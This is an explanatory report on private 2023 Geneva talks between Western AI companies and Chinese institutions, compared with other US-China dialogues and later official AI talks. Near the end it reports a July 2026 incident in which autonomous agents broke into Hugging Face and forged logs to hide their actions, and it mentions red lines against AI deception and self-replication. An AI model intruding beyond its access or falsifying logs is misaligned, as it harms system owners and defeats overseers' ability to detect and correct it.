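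The objection is that the technique works for bad rules as well as good ones. Training that makes a model refuse to explain how to make nerve gas can also make it refuse to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. A Western company that helped Chinese researchers align models with Chinese law could have made censorship more effective. The participants could have reduced this problem by focusing on rules that both countries accept, such as those against helping terrorists, but it's unclear whether they considered this.

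### Were these participants essential for international standards?

One participant claimed that nobody could set international standards for AI safety and alignment without "agreement between this set of actors", and that if they agreed, it would be "much easier to bring the others along". "This set of actors" could mean the two countries or the organisations in the room, so the claim needs testing under both readings.

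If the speaker meant the United States and China, the claim is fairly strong. Most of the leading developers were in these two countries, and a limit on only one of them would not have covered many of the most capable models. Elon Musk made a similar point about the Bletchley summit, saying that talks on AI safety would be meaningless if China did not take part, as quoted in the Asia Business Daily.

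If the speaker meant the organisations in Geneva, the claim is much weaker. Three Western companies and a group of Chinese academics could not set rules for Google, Meta, Baidu or Tencent. Other companies also showed later that they could work on standards together. GZERO Media reported that in September 2024 a coalition including Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu from China and Microsoft, Google and Meta from the United States announced work on security standards for large language models. It did so through the World Digital Technology Academy, a body in Geneva founded in 2023 under a UN framework. Two of the Chinese companies absent from the 2023 meetings were in the coalition, and GZERO Media's list of members doesn't include OpenAI, Anthropic or Cohere.

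However, the coalition dealt with problems such as data leaks and model tampering, which are mostly matters of AI security. A company has a commercial reason to prevent these whatever its rivals do. But a rule that developers must delay a powerful model until it passes a safety test would cost them money and perhaps their lead, so each would want to be sure that the others were obeying it. The participant's argument is more convincing for safety rules of this kind than for security standards.

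The International Organization for Standardization also sets formal standards. National bodies vote on drafts, which can pass despite some objections. In December 2023, the organisation published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how companies manage AI. Countries can agree on such a standard even if the leading laboratories haven't reached an understanding, but its use is voluntary unless a government or customer demands it.

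The prediction that other countries would follow is plausible, because smaller countries often adopt standards that large markets already use. But it is not certain, since the European Union was writing its own AI law in 2023 without waiting for the United States and China to agree. IAPS also suggests including people from third countries even in dialogues mainly about the United States and China. Cohere, a Canadian company, was a modest example of this.

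### The outcome and the plans for more talks

None of the retellings mentions a joint statement or any other agreed text. Even DailyAI, in a broadly favourable article, concluded that little was known about the outcome.

Private talks can produce a public document. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of four days of off-the-record discussion in Beijing among former officials and experts from academia, think tanks and industry. The organisers published the agreement with a list of delegates, so readers know who took part and what they jointly supported, but not who argued for what. That was the eighth round of an established dialogue, and perhaps two first meetings shouldn't be expected to produce the same. The Geneva participants may have disagreed, or may never have tried to write anything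 down. The companies may also have preferred to keep their names off a joint text with Chinese state institutions.

It is also unclear whether the further talks took place. Searches found no record of a third round arranged by the Shaikh Group, or of any meeting on the planned topic of legal codes and norms. This is weak evidence that the talks stopped, because the first Geneva meeting stayed secret for about six months and might never have become public if people with knowledge of the talks hadn't spoken to a newspaper. The publicity in January 2024 could have made the participants more secretive or persuaded some of them to stay away.

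The 2026 Brookings commentary is about the think tank's own long-running dialogue on national security, which is separate from the 2023 meetings. It is therefore not evidence that those meetings continued, although it has Geneva in its title and involves Tsinghua.

When the two governments held their own talks on AI in May 2024, Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, suggested judging the talks by whether they continued. There is no evidence that the company meetings met that standard.

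## What did governments know, and how did people react?

One unnamed negotiator who attended the Geneva meetings said that officials in Washington, London and Beijing knew about them beforehand. No government confirmed this in the coverage described here. The claim also doesn't establish how involved the officials were, because an organiser can tell a government about a private meeting without asking for its opinion or permission.

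### Informed, consulted, approving or directing

An informed official knows that a meeting will take place and perhaps who is going. Organisers consult an official when they ask for advice and are willing to change their plans, for example by dropping computer chips from the agenda. An official approves a meeting by telling the organisers that the government wants it to happen. A government directs a meeting if it chooses the topics or participants, or gives the participants a message to deliver.

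The evidence supports only the claim that the organisers informed the governments. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that they briefed officials first, and Cohen reported that the White House was aware of the planning. The Asia Business Daily wrote that all three governments were "fully aware" in advance, but "fully" is probably the newspaper's own addition. Officials who heard about the meetings at the planning stage would have had time to object or suggest changes, but none of these reports describes anyone doing so.

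The organisers may still have consulted officials to some extent. An official who hears about a plan may well ask who is coming or advise against a topic, and a sensible organiser would listen. But this is a guess about how such conversations usually go.

There is even less reason to assume approval. Americans don't need their government's permission to discuss AI with foreign academics, so an official who heard about the plan and said nothing may have seen no reason to interfere. But staff of public universities and institutes in China generally need their employers' permission to travel abroad for work, so someone in authority had probably agreed to the Chinese participants' trips. That permission could have come from a university office rather than a ministry, and it doesn't mean that the government supported what the travellers said.

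Pentagon and White House officials asked another unofficial delegation that autumn to sound out the Chinese side ahead of Biden's meeting with Xi. The Wire China (2024), a magazine about Chinese business and politics, reported that half a dozen of America's most senior retired officers quietly met retired Chinese officers in Beijing in early November 2023, a week before the two presidents were due to meet. The Americans included Curtis Scaparrotti, a former NATO supreme commander in Europe, and Michael Rogers, a former director of the National Security Agency. None of the accounts of the Geneva meetings describes a request like this.

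It is also unclear which officials the organisers told. They had no obvious single agency to contact in the United States. The Cyberspace Administration of China is the country's leading AI regulator but has no clear American counterpart, according to Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024). The Chinese government had several possible contacts too. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists six Chinese bodies that sent people to the official talks in May 2024, including the foreign ministry, the science ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. A Chinese diplomat could have known about the company meetings without the Cyberspace Administration hearing of them, and White House staff could have known without telling the Commerce Department, which enforces the chip controls.

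### Why organisers tell governments, and why governments want to know

An organiser's main reason for telling governments in advance is to avoid looking as if the participants are hiding the meetings from them. In the United States this is also a legal concern, because the Logan Act, a 1799 law, forbids citizens to negotiate without authority with a foreign government over a dispute with the United States. Prosecutors have hardly ever used it, and a conversation with professors about AI risks would make a weak case. But politicians often mention the law when private citizens meet foreign officials, and an organiser who had told the White House in advance would have a good answer.

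Officials can also warn an organiser about problems. An American official might point out that a company needs a licence before it shares certain technical information with a Chinese institution, or that one of the invited institutions works closely with the army. The Chinese participants had their own reasons to want Beijing informed, since a professor who discussed security matters with foreign companies could get into trouble if the authorities found out later.

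The organisers may also have wanted someone in government to listen to the results. The reports suggest that the participants hoped to influence the British summit, which would have been easier if British officials already knew who they were and why they had met.

Through these talks, American officials could learn which AI risks worried Chinese scientists without offering anything in return, and Chinese officials could learn what OpenAI's staff expected from the next generation of models. Sending an official would have made the meeting more useful to that official's government in some ways, but it would also have turned the meeting into a Track 1.5 dialogue and made it look like the start of negotiations. Staying away also let the governments disown anything a participant said.

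Organisers of a separate Track II dialogue explained in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that they had worked discreetly partly to help the US and Chinese governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. A government is more likely to propose a topic officially if it already knows that the other side won't reject it.

Governments can get this information only if participants report back. That is easy when participants have close government ties, as the influential experts do in the series of unofficial talks described in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). Scientists from AI companies may not know any officials well, and nobody has reported whether those who went to Geneva told their governments what they had heard.

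Beijing had no objection to unofficial dialogue in general. A month before the Geneva story broke, Beijing Review (2023), a Chinese state magazine, praised Track II talks for allowing open and honest conversation between scholars and retired officials. It gave the example of a dialogue that Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, had chaired with Tang Jiaxuan, a former Chinese state councillor. The Geneva meetings differed from this example because they involved employees of American AI companies.

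### Official responses in January 2024

The White House declined to comment on the meetings, according to IndraStra. IndraStra's report is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Cohen's reporting. The White House, OpenAI, Anthropic, Tsinghua and the Shaikh Group did not immediately answer questions from his employer, the Daily Caller News Foundation. They had little time to reply, because Cohen published his article only a day after the Financial Times published its own.

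Three weeks later, Axios also reported that the White House had declined to comment, but its article was about plans for official talks and did not mention the company meetings.

The White House's silence doesn't show that it approved of the meetings. Press officers often refuse to discuss private conversations. If they had confirmed that the White House knew, reporters would have asked why it had let companies discuss AI policy with Chinese state institutions. If the negotiator was right, the press officers could not honestly have denied it.

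The three companies also declined to comment, which left Salman Shaikh to make the case for the talks alone.

The Chinese embassy in London was more forthcoming, but only about China's general policy. DailyAI quotes it in English as supporting the development of "frameworks, norms, and standards based on broad consensus". The phrase "broad consensus" differs in emphasis from what one participant in Geneva had said, which was that a small group should agree first and then bring others along. Chinese diplomats usually argue that all countries, especially developing ones, should have a say in the rules for AI. The embassy may not have meant to criticize the participant's approach, but its statement is poor evidence that Beijing liked it.

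Li Qiang, the Chinese premier, expressed similar views at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 16 January, five days after the story appeared. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, reported that he wanted humans to keep control of machines and spoke of a red line nobody should cross. He also called for AI to benefit most of humanity and for special attention to developing countries. The newsletter's summary contains nothing about the Geneva meetings.

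We found no comments on the meetings from the British government, members of Congress or Chinese state media. They may have commented somewhere, because the search did not systematically cover parliamentary or congressional records or Chinese-language news. Even if British ministers said nothing, we could infer little from that, because they might have wanted to protect a useful channel or taken no interest in it.

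Soon afterwards, on 1 February, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, heard testimony about Chinese AI. Axios reported that Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, testified that the Chinese military gave high priority to AI "across the kill chain", meaning every step from finding a target to attacking it. Axios doesn't report that anyone at the hearing raised the Geneva meetings, but testimony like this helps explain why some Americans were suspicious of any contact with Chinese state institutions.

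The closest thing to a public response from Tsinghua University was an article on the planned government talks by two researchers at its Center for International Security and Strategy. According to a summary in a later issue of AI Safety in China, they wanted more dialogue between companies and between civil society groups, as well as talks through the United Nations. They also suggested that the two countries discuss what AI terms mean and exchange experts. The summary does not connect these ideas with Geneva, so it shows only that some people at Tsinghua openly favoured this kind of contact.

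### How the press interpreted the meetings

Most newspapers presented the meetings as a rare example of cooperation between rivals. Il Sole 24 Ore, Firstpost and DailyAI all used the word "rare". The Asia Business Daily quoted an unnamed foreign outlet making the same judgement, so the description may well have come from the Financial Times.

As far as the public knew, private meetings between staff of leading Western AI companies and Chinese state institutions were unusual, though unofficial dialogue between the US and China was not. On 14 January, three days after the Geneva story, The Wire China reported that Track II dialogues had returned after declining during the Trump years and the pandemic, and asked whether they could really help stabilise relations.

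The Asia Business Daily went further and described a consensus that cooperation between "the two AI powerhouses" was essential. That claim is too broad, since the meetings show only that some experts on both sides were willing to talk while the American government was tightening its chip controls.

Trivium China, which analyses Chinese policy for businesses, offered a different interpretation on 13 January. Under the headline "Subbing in industry", it asked whether companies and experts might succeed where governments couldn't. This fits the dates of the meetings quite well, since the two governments had no agreed dialogue on AI in July and October 2023, but Biden and Xi had agreed to start one by the time Trivium published. It also describes the Western side better than the Chinese side, because the large Chinese developers stayed away.

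American conservative coverage was more suspicious. Cohen's headline accused companies of having "worked covertly" with Chinese experts on AI policy. The same report appeared in the Michigan Star, because the Daily Caller News Foundation lets other publishers with large audiences use its articles for free. Matching headlines on several conservative sites are therefore not independent judgements.

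Cohen wrote about the meetings in a suspicious tone, but he quoted no critic of them and gave no example of harm. He also wrote that the White House reportedly knew about the planning, which weakens the suspicion most because it suggests that the talks were secret from the public but not from the American government.

An unsigned and undated commentary published by Weekly Voice argued openly against the meetings. It called the company representatives naive and warned that Chinese participants could use such meetings for espionage. It also objected to talks with institutions under a government accused of genocide against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. It argued that the companies had not considered how to check whether Beijing kept any agreement, and that they had given Beijing a place to argue for limits on American technology.

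The commentary's main proposal was that the G7, a group of seven large democracies, should agree on a position on AI safety before any company held private talks with China. The author accepted that the American and British governments had been told about the meetings, but considered this insufficient. The objection is fair, because officials could have known about the meetings without anyone making sure that the companies' proposals matched American or allied policy.

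Other claims in the commentary have less support. The author praised companies that had "wisely" stayed away, but Google DeepMind, the only Western company the reports named as absent, gave no public reason. The author also suggested that Chinese institutions gained important scientific knowledge from the meetings, but gave no examples. The broader arguments for and against such private diplomacy do not depend on these claims.

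### Arati Prabhakar's remarks

Two weeks after revealing the meetings, the Financial Times published an interview with Arati Prabhakar, Biden's main science adviser and director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios reports that she said of Beijing, "We have to try to work", and that unspecified "steps have been taken". At an Axios event in Davos, she also said it would be "extremely constructive" if the US and China worked out how to assess whether an AI model is effective, safe and trustworthy.

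Heng and Xu (2024) covered the interview for China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, in *Hopes expressed for collaboration on AI*. According to the fuller text in Asia News Network's *Hopes expressed for US-China collaboration on AI* (2024), Prabhakar expected disagreements about regulation but thought the countries could agree on global technical and safety standards for software. She considered the available tools for assessing AI models "very weak" and said the United States wanted to maintain oversight of AI development without slowing it down.

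The steps Prabhakar mentioned more likely concerned official talks between the US and China than the Geneva meetings. Nothing in the coverage of her interview links them to Geneva. Biden and Xi had already agreed to the talks, and on 26 and 27 January Jake Sullivan met Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat, in Thailand. According to AI Safety in China, both governments announced afterwards that the first round would take place in the spring. Prabhakar's remarks therefore show that the White House wanted to work with China on AI safety, but not what it thought of the companies' meetings.

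The Chinese response to the American offer was favourable in principle but included complaints about trade. At a news conference on 29 January, Wang Wenbin, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that AI required a coordinated response, not "decoupling, severing of supply chains nor fence-building". *For the US, China is a partner rather than a foe* (2024), a Global Times opinion article by a researcher at a Chinese government institute, discussed Prabhakar's remarks on 11 February. It criticised the chip controls and limits on Chinese access to American cloud computing, but supported joint work on technical standards and on keeping AI out of biological weapons. Neither this article nor the China Daily report mentions the Geneva meetings.

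Sourabh Gupta, of the Institute for China-America Studies in Washington, told China Daily that the United States was pursuing cooperation on safety and competition over chips on "entirely separate tracks". He saw little room to trade one for the other and expected the governments to agree only on preventing the most basic harms, especially in military uses.

Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, was more hopeful. He told Axios that through dialogue each side at least learns whom to call in an emergency, and he thought the countries could work on common tests for powerful models before release. But he added, "We are not going to help Beijing red-team their censorship systems", meaning test them for weaknesses. Sheehan was talking about cooperation between governments, but the Geneva participants' planned talks on each society's laws and values would have raised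 the same problem.

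## How did the meetings differ from other unofficial dialogues?

Unofficial talks between China and the West about AI began before 2023, but few dealt with the most advanced systems. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, published in May 2024, Concordia AI counted eight Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues focused on AI since 2022, only two of which dealt mainly with the safety and governance of frontier AI. Most participants were foreign-policy and military experts, with fewer academic scientists, company representatives and specialists in related fields such as biosecurity. By comparison, the United States and China alone had at least 40 unofficial dialogues on all subjects.

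### What the counts include

Concordia AI took these figures from a database it built. It explained how it selected Chinese research papers on AI safety for the same report, but it did not explain how it found the dialogues or decided which to include, and it did not list the eight. The count would miss any dialogues that participants have kept completely secret, so eight is best read as a minimum.

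The figure appears to be a count of dialogues rather than individual meetings. Concordia AI counted the International Dialogues on AI Safety as one dialogue, although its members had already met twice. Counted the same way, the two Geneva meetings would add only one to the total.

It is unclear whether the Geneva meetings are in the database. Concordia AI named the International Dialogues as one of the two dialogues on frontier safety but didn't name the other. The Geneva meetings would fit the description, and they had been public knowledge for four months by then. But Concordia AI may have had another dialogue in mind, or may have left the meetings out because so little was known about them.

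In September 2026, two writers put the number of unofficial dialogues at twelve. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, cited Concordia AI's count of 12 Track II dialogues while discussing the two years since the official talks of May 2024, but he didn't say what period the count covered. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wrote that Chinese and Western groups had held a dozen Track 1.5 and Track II discussions since 2023. Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, didn't give a source for the figure, but she cited Concordia AI's latest annual report elsewhere in the column. That report came out on 14 July 2026, according to the archive of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter, so both writers may have used it.

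The first count starts in 2022 and the second perhaps in 2023, and Kimmel and Thorbecke describe different kinds of talks, so the difference between the counts doesn't mean that exactly four new dialogues began between 2024 and 2026. Neither writer lists the twelve, so it is unclear whether Geneva is among them.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations Between the United States and China?* (2025) is the transcript of a public event where participants described how the dialogue worked. The idea came out of an AI session at a forum Tsinghua hosted in July 2019, after which Brookings approached Fu Ying, then the centre's chair. By January 2025 the two teams had held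 11 rounds, meeting in third countries, or online during the pandemic.

Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while at Brookings, said the founders feared an arms race. If each country built up military AI without knowing what the other intended, they could end up in a conflict neither wanted. The founders limited the dialogue to two countries because rules on nuclear weapons had begun between two superpowers before spreading to others.

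The teams initially kept the talks private and published nothing about them for a few years. They made time for dinners and side conversations, and before the early rounds each side sent the other memos on how it understood the technology. Meserole thought the memos on how AI can fail were the most useful. If American officers believe that their Chinese counterparts don't understand these failures, they may expect China to deploy unsafe weapons quickly and feel pressure to do the same. A memo showing that Chinese experts worry about the same failures weakens that reasoning.

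Jacquelyn Schneider, of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, designed scenarios and war games for the dialogue. In one kind of game, an AI-enabled weapon causes an accident that could escalate into war. She wrote the scenarios so that players couldn't tell which country had caused the accident. When the Chinese and American teams met in person, their experts played on the same side. The teams also took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that each team's choices showed what it feared most.

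The teams also compiled a glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024. They discussed the first six entries, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction", at their ninth meeting, in Munich that February. As Brookings explains, they compared definitions that each government's agencies had already published and did not try to write shared ones. A similar exercise would have been useful in Geneva, where "AI safety" could mean different things in English and Chinese, but nobody has reported one.

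The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has close links to government. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, had been the Pentagon's top policy official under Biden. By spring 2024 the two teams had agreed that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle in Lima that November. Given the dates, the dialogue could have had some influence on the two presidents, but human control had been American policy since 2022, and Kahl and his colleagues had an interest in their project's success.

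They were also open about its limits. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, said falling trust between the countries had held back progress and new American sanctions made the discussions harder. Ryan Hass, of Brookings, said in July 2026 that some rounds had seemed to achieve nothing, while others had moved the dialogue forward considerably (Brookings). If progress in the Geneva talks was similarly uneven, two meetings would have been too few to judge what they might eventually produce.

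### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety started near Oxford in October 2023, the same month as the second Geneva meeting. Senior scientists convened them with help from a small staff. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk worked on the first dialogue and then founded the Safe AI Forum, which now hosts the series. Heide also co-wrote the IAPS paper on how to run such dialogues.

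The scientists met again in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice later that year and in Shanghai in July 2025. The Shanghai meeting dealt with deception by AI systems, and its participants included Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, a Canada-based pioneer of modern AI, according to International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Yao as a signatory of the statements from all three earlier meetings and Hinton as a signatory of those from Beijing and Venice.

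Unlike the Geneva participants, these scientists publish what they agree on. In Beijing they set out five "red lines" for AI systems. A system should not copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, help people develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people. In the statements from their first two meetings, they also called for companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and governance. An outsider can therefore check, for example, whether Zhipu AI has followed a recommendation that its chief executive signed.

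Several people from Chinese industry were involved in the Beijing meeting, including Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng. Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, also signed the statement about catastrophic risk, in a personal capacity. ByteDance had stayed away from Geneva, but Li signed within five months of the second meeting there, so the company's absence is poor evidence that nobody at ByteDance was interested in the subject.

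Zhang Ya-Qin, one of the conveners, said that many governments, including China's, had used the group's statements when making policy (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024). He gave no examples in that remark, though he is well connected in China and may know of some. Fu Ying and Xue Lan, who also signed in Beijing, could have taken the ideas to Chinese officials directly.

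Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the series to the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. The article credits Pugwash with influencing several arms control treaties. Scientists lead both series, but no treaty has been credited to the AI group. Noema also has an interest in the comparison, because its publisher, the Berggruen Institute, was a partner in the Venice meeting. The institute has also helped pay for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

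### Comparing the three

| | Geneva company meetings | Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | International Dialogues on AI Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| First meeting | July 2023 | October 2019 | October 2023 |
| Convener | The Shaikh Group, a private mediation firm | A think tank and a university centre | Senior AI scientists, with the Safe AI Forum as host |
| Participants | Staff of three Western AI companies; experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese state-backed institutions | Experts on security and technology, including former officials | Mainly scientists, with some policy experts and Chinese company leaders |
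| Subject | AI risks, safety research and policy proposals | Military and national security uses of AI | Extreme risks from frontier AI |
| Secrecy | Private until a newspaper reported them; participants still unnamed | Private at first, later partly public | Private discussion, but public statements and signatories |
| Published output | None known | Glossary and commentaries | Joint statement after each of the four meetings listed here |
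| Link to governments | Organisers reportedly briefed three governments | Former officials take part; aims to inform official talks | Some signatories advise governments; statements address governments |
| Public evidence | One newspaper report, mostly from unnamed people | Accounts by named participants | Signed statements and the organisers' own pages |

The clearest difference is that the Geneva meetings included staff from companies building frontier models. Someone at Anthropic can suggest adding a safety test to the company's next round of testing, while a retired Pentagon official would have to recommend it to former colleagues. Company staff also know about problems they haven't yet made public.

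But industry had some presence in other dialogues. Meserole, who left Brookings to run the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers whose founders include OpenAI and Anthropic, said he had taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks throughout their history. People from industry also attended the 2025 dialogue on the digital economy that the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations held with the China-U.S. Green Fund, where semiconductors were one of the subjects. Geneva was unusual in that, as far as the reports show, AI developers' own staff made up the Western side.

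It also meant that the two sides were poorly matched, since Western company employees were meeting Chinese academics and institute staff. Brookings and Tsinghua, by contrast, bring together security experts from both countries, and the International Dialogues bring together scientists.

The convener was also unusual. Brookings and Tsinghua are large institutions with their own specialists, and the conveners of the International Dialogues are among the best-known researchers in the field. The Shaikh Group, a mediator, had no scientific position to defend and didn't compete with any of the participants, which may have made it acceptable to both sides. But a firm that works mainly on other conflicts has less reason to keep an AI dialogue going for years. By contrast, Tsinghua's centre had a group of nearly 30 Chinese experts who contributed to the talks with Brookings and occasionally met among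 themselves, although not all could attend every round.

The lack of a published text from the Geneva meetings is not very unusual. Brookings and Tsinghua waited years before publishing anything, although the scientists at Oxford issued a statement after their first meeting.

Tsinghua's presence was typical of unofficial dialogues. The university supplies the Chinese team for the dialogue with Brookings, and several leading members of the International Dialogues come from there. It has also taken part in talks with Europeans, and Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on International Security* presents the results. Participants discussed who should be accountable when a military AI system does something unintended. A convener looking for Chinese experts with experience of foreign dialogues would naturally have started at Tsinghua.

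Privacy and prior contact with governments were also normal for unofficial dialogues. In May 2024, for example, American and Chinese experts met in Thailand for another dialogue on military AI. American participants talked to DefenseScoop before they left but asked it not to publish until the meeting was over. Their team had discussed its plans with Pentagon officials and intended to brief officials again afterwards. The Geneva organisers reportedly also discussed their plans with government officials beforehand, but it's unclear whether anyone briefed officials afterwards.

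Geneva was not an unusual place to meet. Switzerland is neutral, the city hosts many UN bodies, and neither side has to travel to its rival's territory. Brookings and Tsinghua also meet in third countries. The International Dialogues, by contrast, have held two of their four meetings in China.

### The case for more scientists and companies

*More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024), published three weeks after the official talks of May 2024, argued that Track II dialogues on AI had too few scientists and people from industry. Xu Yanzi works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, and Sun Chenghao works at the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings. They thought that foreign-policy and military experts dominated the dialogues and could focus them too narrowly on geopolitics. Their criticism closely matches Concordia AI's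 findings but does not independently confirm them, because they list a Concordia AI article on these dialogues among their sources.

The best argument for involving AI companies is that people who build AI systems are better placed than diplomats to judge whether a proposed test would work or what a developer could realistically monitor. Xu and Sun suggested joint research on problems such as deepfakes and algorithmic bias, where engineers from both countries could make progress without settling any military question.

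They also argued that scientists could make the dialogues less political, and that academics tend to concentrate on technical matters instead of discussing existential risks in an alarmist way. This is less convincing. The academics in the International Dialogues have put extreme risks at the centre of their work, and scientists signed the 2023 statement on extinction along with company heads. Company staff also have political interests, since export controls affect their competitors and new safety rules could affect their products.

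Xu and Sun don't mention the Geneva meetings, which had tried part of their recommendation a year earlier. Scientists and Western companies attended the meetings but, as far as is known, none of the large Chinese developers did. In a later paper, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that international industry groups consider admitting Chinese companies or starting separate talks with them, particularly on content provenance (tracing where an image or text came from).

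More technical participants could also make a dialogue too optimistic. In 2026 Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China and six people involved in AI safety or Track II work to rate 12 possible topics for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The AI safety and Track II group was more hopeful about almost every topic.

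Kimmel found most of the 13 through his own contacts, so the result is only suggestive. The former officials may have been too pessimistic after years of difficult negotiations, or the AI specialists may not have known how often such negotiations fail. A dialogue that included both groups could at least test their expectations against each other. None of the reports on Geneva indicates whether anyone there had negotiated with the Chinese government.

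## What followed, between governments and between companies?

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, about seven months after the second company meeting there. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which included officials from the Commerce Department. The White House afterwards called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the Americans had raised the misuse of AI, including by China.

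Four attendees later gave the Los Angeles Times a gloomier account. They said the American delegation arrived with high hopes that soon collapsed. The Chinese officials treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) blames a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans had brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese had brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the chip controls lifted.

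The official delegation list complicates this explanation a little, because the Chinese side included the science ministry and the Cyberspace Administration. Those bodies may have sent generalists, or the diplomats may have done most of the talking. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a commentary on Chinese technology policy by someone who takes part in Track II talks, mentions private American complaints about this. The Chinese also had an obvious reason to bring up chips, since the American delegation included officials from the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls.

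Former American officials disagree about whether the Chinese lack of interest was sincere. Jake Sullivan believes it was. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese leaders cared more about spreading AI through their economy than about building systems that match people at every task, so loss of control seemed abstract to them. If so, better technical evidence might have changed the Chinese position. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the talks, doubts that Chinese leaders were so indifferent or so unaware of the risks. He said that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that China had not fallen behind by choice. On his account, the Chinese delegation may have understood the risks and preferred to talk about chips.

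### From the nuclear understanding to Mythos

The two governments made more progress in November 2024 with the Lima understanding on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a broader commitment, because a military could leave the final decision to people and still use AI to interpret radar data or suggest targets.

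Sullivan thought Lima had shown that the countries could "actually do something on AI". He urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue but found little interest. For most of the following year, according to Geopolitechs, American and Chinese negotiations about AI dealt mainly with chips and computing power. The official safety talks lapsed after a single round.

Anthropic's Mythos model helped to revive talks between the two governments. Anthropic announced Mythos in the spring of 2026 but gave access only to a small group of trusted users, because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about Mythos in Washington and Beijing had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel for AI. On 24 April a Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May.

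Accounts of the May summit differ. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the two countries agreed to launch a new round of talks on AI safety. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* says that Trump and Xi discussed the idea but did not formalise it. The two accounts would be reconciled most simply if the leaders agreed in principle and left the date, delegations and agenda for later. Just before the trip, a senior American official had said that the form of any channel was still undecided.

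### The September 2026 dialogue

By September the governments had a concrete incident to discuss. In July nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and forged logs to hide what they had done. If agents like these entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an American attack.

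Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. On 20 September Bessent announced that the United States and China had established an AI dialogue. He said the United States had proposed a system for them to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he didn't explain how it would work. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry confirmed four days later that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI, although they had also held talks in Geneva in 2024.

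The two presidents then endorsed the plan. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that they would set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American announcement was almost identical except for the name. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use this wording, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, but the Chinese text still used "AI".

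Trump didn't present the dialogue as a step towards regulation. On the morning of the summit, he wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same. Hours later, standing next to him, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

The hardest practical question was what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Officials might use the channel every few weeks under Triolo's threshold, but possibly never under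 Chan's.

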